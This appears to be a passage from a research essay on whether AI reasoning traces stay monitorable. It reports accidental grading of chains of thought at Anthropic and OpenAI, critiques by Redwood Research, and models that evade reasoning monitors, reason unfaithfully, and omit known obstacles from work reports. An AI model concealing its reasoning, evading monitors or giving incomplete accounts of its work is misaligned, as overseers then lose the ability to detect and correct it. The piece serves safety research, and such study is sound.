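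One objection is that penalizing particular thoughts gives a model an incentive to hide its plans, but rewarding plain language, as DeepSeek did, does not. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says developers might have to intervene in training to keep reasoning monitorable, or train a translator for it. Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably grade a model's reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only slightly.

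The strength of this objection probably depends on the grader. A language model used to score clarity also processes the content, and might give a lower score to a clear statement of an alarming plan. Korbak and colleagues warn that a penalty on length could lead a model to skip important steps, even though such a penalty looks as neutral as a reward for English. The case for an exception is therefore strong for simple rules like DeepSeek's, and much weaker for graders that process the content.

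### Anthropic's accidental grading

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought. The error affected office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which imitate human judgements and could have given higher scores to reasoning that looked good. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

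Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One of its tests replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so it wasn't relying on meaning hidden in the original wording. But this test can't detect reasoning the model left out. Another test asked models to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls a modest but notable change. Neither test isolates the effect of the error, because neither included a version of Mythos Preview trained without it.

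Fixing the code wouldn't have made the reasoning entirely free of such pressure. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says this line goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

The AI safety group Redwood Research was more troubled by the repetition than by the 8%. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that an earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic's graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

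Redwood argues that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes. If the samples were representative and the reader knew what to look for, the chance that none of the 100 would show the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. To catch the smaller error, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build, though it admits to speculating about how Anthropic works.

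Redwood also notes that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe, so these errors may not be typical of its safety work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and he thinks the errors are not the main reason. Claude models sometimes reason in their answers, so he expects training on answers to affect the chain of thought too.

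### OpenAI's accidental grading

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically. When it ran the system on past training, it found that language models used as graders had been able to see the reasoning of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader evaluated 1.5% of the attempts.

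Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's tests. OpenAI found that graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability.

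OpenAI kept its policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from September, still calls preserving the monitorability of reasoning a core goal of its research.

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, and says the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is about damage the tests could have missed. Suppose the model admitted to wanting power in 0.1% of the graded chains, and the grader gave only those chains a worse score. The model might learn to stop admitting it without changing its reasoning in any other way. The monitorability score wouldn't change, because it doesn't measure such admissions. Comparing the graders wouldn't reveal the problem either. If two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their instructions, nobody would notice a difference in 0.1% of cases.

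In this scenario, the grader's reaction affects 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood gives a figure ten times as high, which appears to be a slip.) Redwood guesses that the training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, so even this small share would be 150 million tokens. If the grader reacted to the reasoning in 1% of the cases it scored, the figure would be 1.5 billion, more than in the longest of Roger's runs with illegible reasoning. The true scale is a commercial secret, so outsiders can't settle the question.

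OpenAI ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and the properties it measured didn't change, even though nearly all the experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear much faster, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test that directly.

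Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed admissions of this kind at about 3%. Even if it did, Redwood expects a monitor would still catch most harmful actions, because they would probably show up in the model's reasoning as it carried them out. The main loss would be an early warning about the model's goals. Redwood also says the published evidence wouldn't convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of choosing what to report. OpenAI did let Redwood read a draft, and added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

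Both Redwood posts conclude that small accidents may matter less than other influences on reasoning. Even if a company stopped grading chains of thought entirely, training on answers or on the output of older models could still make them less informative.

### Less monitorable without grading

This concern became more pressing when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning.

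Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning. Astra's chains of thought often left out evidence a monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, most of the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared, but it persisted on two tests. In one, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified each answer as if Astra had reached it independently.

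Astra also needs written reasoning less. The UK government's AI Security Institute found signs that the length of task a model can do without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because models could misbehave in more ways without writing out a plan.

Models' ability to control their reasoning has also changed sharply. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 models on instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. None of the leading models complied more than 15.4% of the time, and in one small open model, the rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either. Six months later, OpenAI compared chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied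 in only 1.7% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is quite confident that changes to the network's design aren't responsible, and it found that control rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning. When told to evade monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. Astra presumably didn't need any reasoning to answer the trivia question. OpenAI released the model partly because, in its tests, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

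Later models haven't reversed the trend. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The problem also extends to Anthropic, which in September described Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of their reasoning.

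These results show that leaving the reasoning ungraded isn't enough. They don't show that grading it would have been better, and it might well have made things worse. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI doesn't seem to have any plan to fix the problem. That is a little harsh, because the September card lists several lines of research, including monitors that read the network's internal activity and training that encourages monitorability without rewarding concealment. OpenAI admits that these may not work. Such training would also move OpenAI from leaving reasoning alone to training for legibility in some form. One candidate method is Anwar and colleagues' reward for informative reasoning, which doesn't use a monitor's verdict.

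### Free reasoning and a clear answer

A developer can also leave the reasoning ungraded and reward clarity only in the final answer, or in a summary written for the user. This gives the user readable text without training the model to polish the reasoning that a monitor reads.

Companies sometimes grade a model's answers but not its reasoning. Anthropic shows users automatic summaries of its models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues explain why a company might hesitate to show the reasoning itself. If users could see it, they could spot and report problems, but the company would also have legal and reputational reasons to make the reasoning look safe, and might start training the model to do so. The researchers don't recommend for or against showing it.

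Astra shows that a model's answers can become more informative while its reasoning becomes less so. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. On two tests, this was because Astra's answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. Some of the other gains were less desirable. For example, Astra scored better on one test because it hid confidential figures more clumsily than its predecessor. A monitor that saw everything, including the reasoning, generally still did worse with Astra.

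Under this compromise, a clear summary can still leave things out. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Suppose a coding agent has to run twelve tests, can't run three because a file is missing, and reports that nine tests passed. The report is clear and true, but the user will probably think the work is finished. A grader who sees only the report would have no reason to mark it down.

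To catch the omission, the grader has to compare the report with something else. If it uses the chain of thought, the agent can earn the reward by mentioning the missing file in the report or by leaving it out of the reasoning too, so the reward still influences the reasoning. Comparing the report with a log of the agent's commands and error messages avoids this, because the log will show the missing file whatever the agent writes in its reasoning. But a log doesn't record motives. If an agent recommended a treatment because the patient seemed to want it, that motive may appear only in the reasoning.

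Using a separate model to write the summary, like Kim and Lee's translator, wouldn't solve the problem of omissions either, because rewarding a summariser for pleasing its readers could also teach it to leave out what they don't want to hear.
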